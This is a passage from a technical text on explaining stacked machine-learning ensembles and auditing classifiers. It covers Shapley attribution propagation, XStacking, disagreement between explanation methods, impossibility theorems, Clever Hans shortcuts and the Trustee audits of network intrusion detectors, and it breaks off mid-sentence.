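| B | 2.1 | 0.7 | 3 | 0 | 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 |
| C | -0.2 | -0.1 | 2 | 2 × (-0.1) = -0.2 | 0 |
| Total | 4.0 | | | 0.1 | 3.9 |

The totals match the black-box result, but the auditor can now also see which inputs led to each classifier's contribution. The same timestamp produced 1.8 of A's 2.1 and all of B's contribution, so their agreement about the case is less independent than it looked.

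Chen and colleagues prove by induction that the attributions at every layer add up to the change in the final output. This is true of the last layer because the method used there must divide the whole change among that layer's inputs. Now suppose it is true of layer i + 1. In the table for layer i, each column adds up to the change in one output. Dividing that output's credit by this change and multiplying the column by the result redistributes exactly the original credit. Layer i therefore has the same total as layer i + 1, and so on back to the inputs. Shapley values give no credit to an output that didn't change, so it has none to redistribute.

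The proof requires only that each layer's own attributions add up. Chen and colleagues use exact formulas for linear models, a fast algorithm called TreeSHAP for trees, and DeepLIFT for neural networks. An auditor could also use KernelSHAP for other types of component. LIME wouldn't meet this requirement, because its coefficients needn't add up.

### Averaging over baselines

With a single baseline, any input that has the same value in both cases gets no credit. If the ordinary case had come from the same time as the flagged one, the timestamp's attribution would have been zero, however heavily A and B relied on it. Chen and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation for every baseline in a set D and average the results:

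attribution = (1/|D|) × Σ ψ_1(x, x′), summed over the baselines x′ in D

Averaging over many baselines is different from comparing with one average case, as Lundberg and Lee's original version of the method did. The two are equivalent for linear models, but otherwise only the average over baselines matches the definition of the Shapley value. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that classifies photographs. With an all-black image as the baseline, dark pixels got very little credit, even when the object in the picture was black. The dark parts of the object got substantial credit when the baselines were 1,000 random training images. In a separate check, they found that 1,000 baselines were enough for consistent attributions.

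In these calculations, a missing input takes its baseline value, even if that value is implausible alongside the others. For debugging, Chen and colleagues still prefer this to the plausible replacements that Covert and colleagues favour. Plausible replacements can give credit to inputs that the model never uses, and they are much harder to compute.

### When the rule is only an approximation

If the meta-learner is linear, the division by the change in a base score cancels out, and the rule multiplies each base classifier's attributions by that classifier's weight in the meta-learner. The result is exact if the base attributions are exact, except when the inputs' effects on a base score cancel and leave it unchanged. For example, if one input raises A's score by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the rule gives neither input any credit through A.

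The rule is generally an approximation when the meta-learner is non-linear. The running example becomes non-linear if the auditor explains the decision instead of z. The Shapley values of A, B and C are then 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The rule assigns six sevenths of A's half and all of B's half to the timestamp, giving it 0.93 and behaviour 0.07. The true values are 1 and 0, since the mixed cases show that the timestamp raises the flag on its own and that behaviour never changes the decision.

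This example also illustrates Chen and colleagues' warning that the rule doesn't guarantee implementation invariance, the property that two models with identical outputs for all inputs get identical attributions. If someone rewrote the stack as a single program that made the same decisions, an exact method would give the timestamp all the credit, whereas the rule gives it 93% in the two-level version. The attributions therefore depend partly on how the developer divided the calculation into components.

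A meta-learner made of trees can produce much larger distortions, because a tiny change in a base score may carry it across a threshold. Suppose one input adds 0.30 to a base score and another subtracts 0.29, for a net rise of 0.01, and this rise receives a credit of 0.5 at the meta-learner. Dividing the credit by the rise gives 50 per unit, so the two inputs get 15 and −14.5. These still add up to 0.5, but neither figure sensibly describes what the input did. An auditor should check for very small divisors before interpreting large attributions of opposite sign.

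In an earlier workshop paper, *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) call passing non-linear attributions back linearly "clearly an approximation". The journal version of the later paper describes the method as biased and justifies the bias by the method's speed. Chen and colleagues suggest using the method for debugging and for finding patterns worth studying further. For high-stakes decisions, they say it may be better to choose a method with stronger guarantees and run it to completion, or to use a model people can interpret directly.

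### Tests on health and credit data

Chen and colleagues tried the rule on a stack that predicts mortality from NHANES, a large American health survey. The stack's base classifiers were five neural networks of the same design. The researchers compared three ways of combining the networks' scores: a plain average, logistic regression, and boosted trees. The average did better than any single network, logistic regression did better still, and the trees did best.

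The attributions at the meta-learner's level were more surprising than those of the original inputs. Logistic regression relied mainly on networks 2 and 4, the two most accurate. But in the stack with boosted trees, a high score from network 4 lowered the final prediction. Presumably the trees used that score to correct the other networks' scores, which would have been closely correlated with it, though Chen and colleagues don't test this. A performance-weighted average would have given network 4 a large positive weight, which is the wrong direction for its influence in this stack.

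Attributions for the original inputs looked reasonable for most of the models, so an auditor who examined only those could have missed the reversal. This is a good reason to keep the intermediate results. A black-box method could also produce them, but would need a separate calculation for each level.

The credit experiment used data on home equity lines of credit (HELOC), which are loans secured on the borrower's house. Chen and colleagues split the 22 inputs among three simulated institutions. One produced a "fraud score" from three inputs, and another produced a "credit score" from nine. The third, a bank, combined the two scores with the remaining ten inputs to predict whether the applicant would repay. Both scores were also predictions of repayment, so the arrangement was a stack whose meta-learner, the bank's model, received some original inputs as well.

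When Chen and colleagues explained only the bank's model, the fraud and credit scores were among the most important inputs. That explanation would be little help to an applicant who wanted to know what the scores were based on. When they passed the attributions back to the inputs of those scores, they found that the fraud score depended heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the time since the last missed payment.

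The institutions wouldn't have to share their models to do this. The bank would calculate the credit for each outside score and send it to the company that produced the score. That company would divide the credit among its own inputs and return the result. They would all have to cooperate and use the same baselines, and the bank would have to trust the attributions it got back.

Splitting the work also reduces the computation. Even an exact calculation, which evaluates every coalition, would need 8 evaluations for the fraud model, 512 for the credit model and 4,096 for the bank's, or 4,616 in total for each baseline. Treating the whole pipeline as a black box would need about 4.2 million.

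Chen and colleagues compared methods by replacing the five inputs that had the largest positive or negative attributions and measuring how much the output changed. The rescale rule was competitive with KernelSHAP and IME, a sampling method for Shapley values, and was several orders of magnitude faster than both. It did much better on the test than LIME and was about ten times faster.

They got similar results with a network that extracted features from images of handwritten digits and passed them to boosted trees. The rule was about ten times faster than the black-box methods. When they replaced the most important tenth of the pixels, the rule beat KernelSHAP and LIME and roughly matched IME. Each black-box method was allowed 100,000 samples, and fewer would have narrowed the speed gap but made the estimates noisier.

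The workshop paper reports a related test on simulated data, with a neural network feeding a tree model. The 60 inputs came in groups of three near-duplicates, and only one in each group affected the outcome. Chen and colleagues hid all the inputs, then revealed them in order of importance and measured how quickly the predictions improved. The rule did slightly better than IME and KernelSHAP. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to sampling noise in those two methods.

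These experiments have some weaknesses as evidence about real credit systems. The HELOC pipeline had an AUC of only 0.681. The bank's model also learned from scores that the other two models had given to their own training examples, so it may have relied on those scores more than a properly trained stack would. The attributions are still valid, because they describe the model as it was.

The same rule can explain errors if the auditor adds the loss as a final layer. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model on NHANES data from 1999 to 2008 and tested it on later years. They changed the units of body weight from kilograms to pounds in the last four years of the test data. The AUC fell only from 0.868 to 0.860, but the loss attributions for people who died showed that weight was causing many of the errors. The fault was hard to see among survivors because the model associated higher weight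 with lower mortality, so it became more confident in predictions that were already right.

### Building attributions into the stack

All these methods explain an existing stack. In XStacking, Garouani and colleagues change the stack itself by training the meta-learner on the base classifiers' Shapley values. With K classifiers and d inputs, the meta-learner receives K × d numbers per case instead of K scores.

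For the flagged case, the Shapley values for behaviour and timestamp would be 0.1 and 0.6 from A, 0 and 0.7 from B, and −0.1 and 0 from C. An ordinary meta-learner's input shows that A and B both scored 0.9. The input in XStacking also shows that both scores came mostly from the timestamp. The scores can still be recovered, because each classifier's Shapley values add up to its score minus a constant.

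Garouani and colleagues compared XStacking with traditional stacking on 29 datasets, using decision trees, linear models and neural networks as base classifiers. XStacking was at least as accurate as traditional stacking on 16 of the 17 classification datasets when the meta-learner was a support vector machine, and on 14 when it was boosted trees. The accuracy gains included 2.6% on one dataset and 5.9% on another. With the support vector machine, XStacking also did better on 11 of the 12 regression datasets. On one of those, the mean squared error fell from 22.4 to 11.3.

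They describe the extra computation as moderate, but it continues after training because the stack needs a new set of Shapley values for every case it scores.

The gains are plausible, but they may not come from the explanations themselves. Shapley values contain information about the original inputs that the scores alone leave out. A stack that passes those inputs directly to its meta-learner might improve in the same way, and a comparison with traditional stacking can't rule this out. The training procedure is also unclear. Garouani and colleagues mention cross-validation, but their printed algorithm trains each base classifier on the full training set and then calculates its Shapley values on the same examples. Following the algorithm as printed would risk the overfitting that out-of-fold predictions prevent.

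Garouani and colleagues tested meta-learners such as support vector machines and boosted trees, which can combine dozens of attributions in ways that nobody can read from the fitted model. Their claim that the result is "inherently interpretable" is therefore hard to accept for these meta-learners. An auditor would know what each input to the meta-learner represents, but would still need one of the other methods to find out how it affected the decision. The evidence Garouani and colleagues give for their claim is that the important features matched what people familiar with the subject would expect, which doesn't show that the explanation is correct.

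Column names can also mislead. A's attribution for the timestamp may depend on behaviour, because the timestamp can matter more in some kinds of traffic than in others. A meta-learner that relies on that column would then be relying partly on behaviour. Receiving the attributions as inputs also doesn't lead the meta-learner to give the timestamp less weight if the timestamp predicts attacks throughout the training data.

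A linear meta-learner would make XStacking easier to audit, since its score would be a weighted sum of named attributions. The running example would have only six attributions, and a developer could set the weights of the timestamp columns to zero. But an attribution of 0.6 only measures how much the timestamp contributed to A's output in this case, not which times make A more likely to flag a case, or why.

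## Whether an explanation of the stack is accurate

In the invented network monitor, the timestamp accounts for 3.9 points of the 4.0-point difference between the ordinary case and the flagged one. Whether that figure is accurate depends on what we compare it with.

An explanation has fidelity if it agrees with the model. The 3.9 attributed to the timestamp is faithful, because giving the flagged case an ordinary timestamp lowers z by that amount, from 1.6 to −2.3. An explanation is stable if it agrees with other explanations, such as those from another method, a retrained stack or a nearly identical case. It is true about the world if it agrees with whatever caused the outcome. Afternoons don't cause attacks, so it would be a mistake to read the 3.9 as a fact about attackers.

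An explanation can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a method that attributed every decision by every model to the timestamp would be perfectly stable but mostly wrong.

### The credit-scoring stack

Pratama and Tseng measured several of these properties on their loan-default stack. They used 32,581 loan applications from a public dataset, 21.8% of which ended in default. Four of the five base classifiers are collections of boosted trees, with depths ranging from 3 to 8 so that they would make different mistakes, and the fifth is a neural network. Pratama and Tseng trained the stack on 26,064 applications, using out-of-fold predictions, and tested it on the other 6,517.

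The stack had an AUC of 0.9539, compared with 0.9396 for the best single model tested, a random forest. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.016), even though the test was biased against finding one. But at the chosen thresholds, the stack detected 1,058 of the 1,422 defaults and wrongly flagged 40 good applicants, while the random forest detected 1,052 and wrongly flagged 44. If a missed default costs between five and twenty times as much as a wrongly declined applicant, using the stack instead of the random forest reduces the total cost by less than 2%, and the lender has a second layer of models to explain.

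### Disagreement between methods

Pratama and Tseng ranked the 17 inputs by their SHAP values on 100 test applications and by their LIME coefficients on 50. Eight inputs were in both top tens. They compared the order of those eight using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The methods agreed on 20 of the 28 pairs and disagreed on 8, so tau was 0.43. Unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this strong 18% of the time.

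With only eight inputs, the test could easily miss a moderate correlation, so the p-value of 0.18 doesn't show that the rankings are unrelated. But tau leaves out the most serious disagreements, because it covers only inputs that both methods ranked highly. For example, LIME's top input, whether the applicant owns a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

The base classifiers agreed with one another much more closely. When Pratama and Tseng applied SHAP to each one, pairs of classifiers shared an average of 8.6 of their top ten inputs and had an average tau of 0.78. Loan grade and the size of the loan relative to income were in every classifier's top three. In this stack, changing the explanation method altered the ranking more than changing the classifier did. This isn't very surprising, since four of the classifiers are boosted trees trained on the same data.

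SHAP and LIME differ partly because they measure different things. A LIME coefficient is a slope, while a SHAP value is a share of the prediction's change from the baseline, so an input with a steep slope but an average value can have a large LIME coefficient and a small SHAP value. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares the two methods when a model receives age in bins. Changes in age's SHAP value correlated with changes in the prediction at 0.42 to 0.76, compared with about 0.10 for LIME. LIME also varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP between repeated runs on the same case.

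Explanations of the same prediction often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six explanation methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Explanations can also disagree when the same method is applied to different models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares pairs of models that make matching predictions. In 35.4% of the pairs, the rank correlation between the two models' attributions was below 0.5. The share was under 20% for a dataset with four inputs and over 60% for one with 856. According to the paper, the gaps should be largest between tree models and linear ones, when the data contain interactions that only the trees can use. That would fit the close agreement among Pratama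 and Tseng's classifiers, none of which is linear. The title of *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) suggests that an auditor can't assume a method that was stable on one model will be stable on another.

Pratama and Tseng also sorted the explained applications into five clusters and found that, within clusters, the attributions typically varied by more than their own mean. They conclude that similar applicants get materially different explanations. The stack itself may cause these differences, since perturbing the inputs by about 1% moved the predicted probability of default by 7.8 percentage points on average. If two nearly identical applicants get very different scores, faithful explanations of those scores have to differ too.

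### Why income's attribution changes sign

For each input, Pratama and Tseng calculated the share of applicants for whom its SHAP value had the more common sign. For income the share was 0.53, so income raised the predicted risk for about half the applicants and lowered it for the rest. They describe this as close to a coin flip and partly attribute it to interactions, such as income having a different effect when the loan is large.

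Income's attribution would change sign even without interactions, however.

 
Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the formula for a model that simply adds up a separate effect for each input:

SHAP value of input j = g_j(x_j) − average of g_j over the baseline cases

Here g_j(x_j) is the effect of input j at its actual value. Suppose that each extra $10,000 of income lowers any applicant's predicted risk by one percentage point, and that the average income is $60,000. An applicant who earns $80,000 gets a SHAP value of −2 points for income, and one who earns $40,000 gets +2. The sign of the SHAP value differs between applicants even though extra income has the same effect on all of them.

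The figure of 0.53 is therefore weak evidence of instability. A better test would be to raise each applicant's income, run the stack again and record whether the predicted risk goes up or down. Even then, the auditor would have to decide whether to change another input, the loan as a share of income. If income rises and the share stays the same, the applicant couldn't exist. If the share falls as well, the test measures the combined effect of two inputs.

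### Correlated inputs and the missing default

Prior default ranked sixteenth of the 17 inputs, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.002. Most people would expect it to matter more, and it had one of the largest coefficients in a logistic regression on the same data.

Pratama and Tseng's explanation is that the lender's loan grade already reflects the applicant's credit history. Suppose a past default moves an applicant from grade B to grade D, and the stack uses only the grade. Removing the default from the stack's input but leaving the grade at D doesn't change the score, so SHAP attributes none of the score to the default. But if the applicant had never defaulted, the grade would have been B and the score would have been lower. A rejection notice that left out the default, they write, "may be accurate about the model and still misleading about the decision".

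This is plausible, but they don't test it or document how the lender set its grades. The logistic regression also had the grade as an input, so the contrast between the models may only reflect how each divides credit among correlated inputs.

Filling in only plausible values, as Covert and colleagues recommend, would attribute more of the prediction to prior default, because a default makes a poor grade more likely. Sarpong and Commey note that this version of SHAP and the usual one agree in general only when the inputs are independent. They also warn that neither version measures a causal effect without further assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions.

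Correlation between inputs also limits how stable a ranking of them can be. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that if retraining can reverse the order of two correlated inputs, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. A faithful ranking matches the model's own attributions, a stable ranking stays the same after retraining, and a complete ranking has no ties.

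Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on income than on the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and another run produces a model that relies more on the ratio. A complete ranking must put one of these features first, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of the models. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions in 68% of them.

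The proposed remedy is to retrain the model at least 25 times, average the attributions and report ties where the order is unclear. The averages describe what the training procedure tends to produce, but they don't explain why a particular stack declined an applicant. To explain that decision, an auditor should use attributions that are faithful to that stack, even if they would change with retraining. The lender should still know that the "main reason" in its letter might have been different with another random seed.

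Another option is to credit groups of correlated inputs, such as the duplicates A and B in the network monitor. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows theoretically that attributions to single inputs can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that attributions to groups can succeed.

### An explanation in words

Applicants need reasons in words, so Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model, Phi-2, the four strongest attributions for a case and their signs, and prompted it to write two or three sentences. They audited the result for one applicant, a 34-year-old renter with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The stack predicted a 94% probability of default.

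The text was fluent and correctly described the risk as high. But it listed age, income and the venture as factors that increased the risk, when all three had negative attributions. It omitted the loan amount, which had by far the largest attribution. Pratama and Tseng suspect that the language model relied on general associations, such as venture loans being speculative, instead of the numbers it was given.

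They say that one audited case can't establish how often this happens, but it is enough to refute the claim in their earlier draft that the texts accurately reflected the attributions. They recommend checking automatically that every factor in the text was on the list, that its direction matches, and that the strongest factor appears. If a text fails, the lender can use a fixed template instead.

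These checks only test whether the text is faithful to the attributions, so a text could pass all three and still be wrong about the stack. The attributions blended SHAP and LIME scores. Pratama and Tseng describe the blending as an average of normalised magnitudes that discards the sign, but they don't explain where the signs in the prompt came from.

### The impossibility theorems

Auditors can't answer some of their questions even with exact attributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the average baseline output, which differs from Caraker and colleagues' sense of the word. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input gets the attribution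 that its effect would get alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

Suppose four classifiers read only the time of day, and an auditor explains a case from 14:00 using a case from 02:00 as the baseline. Because there is only one input, completeness requires its attribution to equal the difference between the two cases' scores.

| Classifier | 13:00 | 14:00 | 15:00 | 02:00 | Attribution |
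|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Falling | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Flat | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Rising, but high at night | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |

An attribution of 0.7 doesn't show whether the score rises, falls or stays the same around 14:00, and the score can still depend on the time when the attribution is 0. Linearity extends this argument to models with many inputs.

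The general theorem needs two assumptions. First, the input can vary around the case, and some of the baseline lies outside the range the auditor is asking about. Second, the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't.

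Now take any rule that looks only at the attribution and decides which of two behaviours the model has near the case. Let sensitivity be the rule's lowest probability of raising an alarm among models with the suspect behaviour, and specificity its lowest probability of staying silent among models with the other behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves equality, so in the worst case no such rule beats guessing.

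This affects two common audit questions: whether an applicant should raise or lower some input to get a better score, and whether the model is sensitive to an input it should ignore, such as a timestamp or a watermark on an X-ray. Researchers do use attributions to answer such questions. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival measure.

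A worst-case theorem does not show how attributions perform on ordinary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, moved individual inputs by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether the attributions had predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

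None of those models was a stack or a collection of trees. Günther and colleagues cover single trees but define success differently. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone would have allowed. In this sense, SHAP values are uninformative for trees of unlimited depth but informative if the recipient knows a limit on the depth. A limit may not help much in practice, though. One of Pratama and Tseng's base classifiers adds up 500 trees of depth 8, which is equivalent to one tree with a depth of up to 4,000.

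### Questions that attributions can still help with

Günther and colleagues say their results do not make such explanations wrong or useless. They think attributions are still useful for exploring data and debugging code, where a misleading hint does little harm. They worry about high-stakes uses, in which people draw conclusions about how the model would treat other cases.

The theorems also do not address why the output differs between two particular cases, which is the question a single-baseline attribution is designed to answer. In the network monitor, running the stack on the mixed cases answered that question directly.

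For questions about nearby cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same approach on a larger scale: define the question precisely, then run the model many times. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a score changes by at least ε when one input moves by up to δ, and knows that the score can't change by more than L per unit of input. With n random tries, the test never raises a false alarm, and its worst-case sensitivity is

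1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, five tries give a sensitivity of 92%. For ten inputs that may act in combination, meeting the same standard takes about 20,000 runs. The guarantee doesn't cover a stack of trees, whose score can jump at a threshold. Even then, trying many values is more direct than inferring the answer from an attribution.

People can also design models to mislead attribution methods, so an auditor who doesn't trust the developer has another reason to test the model directly.

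Attribution methods can give provable answers to some narrow questions. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that, in general, a low average SHAP value doesn't mean a model can do without an input. It gives an example of a function that clearly depends on an input whose SHAP value is zero for every realistic case. This is possible because the calculation also uses unrealistic cases, where the function's outputs can hide the dependence. But if the auditor shuffles every column of the data independently before calculating the SHAP values, a low average does show that removing the input would have little effect on the output. Pratama and Tseng could run this check on prior default. A low result would show that the stack barely uses the default record itself, but the lender's grade could still depend on that record.

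## Right answers for the wrong reasons

A faithful explanation sometimes shows that a model gets its right answers from something unrelated to the task. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) reported a well-known example in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

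Researchers compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing twenty kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the image and passes the summary to a linear model. The other was a deep neural network already trained on a much larger collection of images. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures that contain an object above pictures that don't. The Fisher vector classifier scored 80.45% for horses, and the network scored 81.60%. Horses were one of the few classes on which the older design scored about as well as the network. Over all twenty classes, the Fisher vector classifier averaged 60% and the network averaged 72%.

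Lapuschkin and colleagues then made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes a model's output backwards through the model and divides it among the pixels. The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heat maps often highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag, a line of text from the website that supplied the photograph. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing this.

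To check the heat maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the photographs. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. These edits are better evidence than the heat maps because they show that the tag changes the decision without relying on the attribution method.

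### Sorting heat maps into strategies

Nobody wants to inspect thousands of heat maps by hand. Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, groups similar ones so that a person can look at a few from each group:

1. Compute a heat map for every image in a class, and shrink the maps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20.
2. Link each map to the maps most similar to it.
3. Form the matrix L = D − W. W has a 1 for every linked pair and 0 elsewhere, and D has each map's number of links on its diagonal.
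4. Compute the eigenvalues of L (in practice, of a rescaled version) and sort them from smallest to largest. Look for a sudden jump.

If the maps form completely separate groups, L has one zero eigenvalue per group. A few links between groups raise some of these eigenvalues slightly above zero, but there is still a jump to the next eigenvalue. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and fourth, and SpRAy sorted the maps into four groups. One group contained horses with riders, another contained hurdles and other showjumping scenery, and the other two contained source tags, one in portrait photographs and one in landscape photographs. The network's horse maps formed a single group.

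SpRAy also found a problem in the network, which had looked like the sounder model. The network accepts only square images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded the photographs by repeating the border pixels. This usually gave aeroplane photographs plain blue padding, which the network had learned to use. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this problem when they inspected the heat maps themselves.

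An auditor could use SpRAy on a stack's base classifiers, with attributions for traffic measurements in place of heat maps. It should work best at finding strategies that a classifier uses in only some cases. If a classifier relied on the timestamp in every case, its attributions might form one group, with no jump for the auditor to notice.

### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail in more challenging conditions, such as real use. They distinguish four kinds of feature by where a rule based on them works. The examples here are for a network monitor:

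| Feature | Training data | New data from the same source | Data from elsewhere | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | fails | fails | fails | The last digit of a connection's serial number |
| Overfitting | works | fails | fails | The exact packet sizes of memorised connections |
| Shortcut | works | works | fails | The afternoons on which someone recorded the attacks |
| Intended | works | works | works | A burst of connection attempts to many ports |

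"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives the example of a neural network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training data, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learns the positions instead of the shapes, and its accuracy falls to chance when the objects appear elsewhere. Nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the intended rule.

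A random test set exposes overfitting but not shortcuts, because it comes from the same source as the training data. Shortcuts also differ from random errors, which follow no pattern and needn't become more common in data collected elsewhere. A shortcut may cause no errors on the test set, then cause systematic errors wherever the feature it relies on is no longer correlated with the label.

A shortcut is harder to distinguish from a legitimate predictor that isn't a cause. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. The moon's phase affects both, so the light predicts the tides fairly well, although changing the light wouldn't change the tides. They found very few machine-learning papers in which researchers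 judge correlations by causation. Researchers instead ask whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it holds on new data, whether a person would use it, and whether using it does harm.

These questions can have different answers. A pattern of packet timings that no human analyst would think of may still hold on every network. And a standard that accepted only causes of an attack would rule out most of what an intrusion detector needs, since a flood of packets is an effect of an attack, as a fever is an effect of an infection. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) points out that predictions based on symptoms can fail once somebody intervenes on the symptoms. An attacker can slow down a flood without ending the attack, just as medicine can lower a fever without curing the infection.

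*Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, uses a more practical test, under which a correlated feature is harmful if it alone can trigger a prediction when the object is absent. The source tag did this with the picture of the sports car, and the timestamp does it in the invented network monitor.

### Imitating a detector with a decision tree

Most attribution methods explain one case at a time. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, introduced Trustee, which instead imitates a whole classifier with a surrogate model, in this case a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, so a person can read it if it is small enough. Trustee builds the tree as follows:

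1. Run the classifier on its training data and record its predictions.
2. Draw a random sample of these cases, such as 30%. Train a tree on part of the sample to predict the classifier's outputs, and test it on the rest.
3. Add another copy of each case that the tree got wrong, so that later samples contain more of them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, perhaps 50 times, and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
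5. Prune that tree to the k branches that handle the most cases. Ten is a reasonable starting value for k.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, perhaps ten times, and choose the tree that agrees most often with the others.

Trustee measures fidelity with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Trustee compares the tree's flags with the classifier's flags instead of the true labels, so a tree that matches the classifier on every input, including its mistakes, has perfect fidelity.

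Trustee also produces a "trust report" for a human expert, which shows the pruned tree and how many cases each branch handles. A tree with only a few questions suggests a shortcut, although the task may simply be easy. The report also shows how well the classifier performs after retraining without its most important inputs. If it does just as well, the data probably contain many spurious correlations. The expert can also check whether the inputs have values that would be plausible in real traffic. One confirmed problem shows that the classifier isn't trustworthy, but Jacobs and colleagues stress that it may still be untrustworthy if the expert finds none.

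### What Trustee found in published detectors

One published neural network distinguished virtual private network (VPN) traffic from other traffic with precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Trustee reproduced all of the network's decisions on the test cases with a decision tree of three questions, each about a single byte. The bytes contained no information about VPNs. In the public dataset, all the non-VPN recordings had an extra header that about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked, so the same byte position held a protocol number in most VPN samples and part of a hardware address in the other samples.

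Another case involved Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server leak the contents of its memory. Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest on CIC-IDS-2017, a popular dataset of simulated attacks, and it detected Heartbleed perfectly. But the test set had only three Heartbleed examples, and in all the recorded Heartbleed attacks the attacker kept the connection open. When they generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that closed the connection after stealing data, the forest detected none of them.

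A third detector, nPrintML, reads 4,480 features, most of them single bits from packet headers, and had an F1 score of 0.999 on the same dataset. Its tree began with the time-to-live field, a counter that the sender's operating system sets, often to 64 or 128, and that each router on the way reduces by one. The attacks in the dataset came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside, so the counter separated them. Jacobs and colleagues removed this field and other important ones until only one header field remained, and the retrained model still scored 0.990. But on traffic from their own campus, the original model averaged 0.282 and detected none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows, which are attempts to overwhelm a server.

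Jacobs and colleagues also examined Kitsune, an ensemble of neural networks that feeds its members' outputs into a further network to give each packet an anomaly score. On a recording of the Mirai malware, which takes over household devices, a tree with three branches imitated Kitsune with a fidelity of 0.94 using only the volume of traffic. When they spaced out some of the attack packets, Kitsune's scores fell into the range for harmless traffic. They don't conclude that Kitsune would fail on other attacks.

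### Using Trustee on a stack

Trustee needs only a model's predictions on submitted cases, so it can treat an entire stack as one classifier. An auditor could also fit a tree to each base classifier, using the original inputs, and another to the meta-learner, using the base scores. In the invented monitor, the trees for A and B should both test the timestamp near the top. That would show an overlap between the two components that the tree for the whole stack would hide.

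A small tree can mislead even if its fidelity is high. Jacobs and colleagues altered the three bytes used in the VPN tree so that, by the tree's logic, the neural network should have misclassified every VPN sample. The network's F1 score stayed at 0.955, so it didn't depend on the tree's rules, even though they gave the same answers. It had other shortcuts, and its score fell to 0.856 when they altered bytes 32 to 63 and to 0.398 when they altered the first 128 bytes.

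The Heartbleed tree has a similar problem. Its top split identifies the attack by the size of the server's largest response. The 1,000 new attacks had similar response sizes, so the tree would presumably have flagged them all, while the forest flagged none. A tree that matches the model on the original data may not match it on different data, where shortcuts matter most.

Pruning also removes rules that apply to few cases. If a stack uses a shortcut only for a rare attack, the auditor will probably never see the branch that contains it. The trees can vary between runs too. In 50 runs on the Heartbleed forest without step 6, a few trees agreed with the others on only about 80% of cases.

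Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, object that methods like Trustee depend on the particular classifier and explanation technique. Their tool, BiasSeeker, looks for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a model, and they applied it to 19 public datasets of network traffic. For each packet field X and label Y, it calculates the adjusted mutual information:

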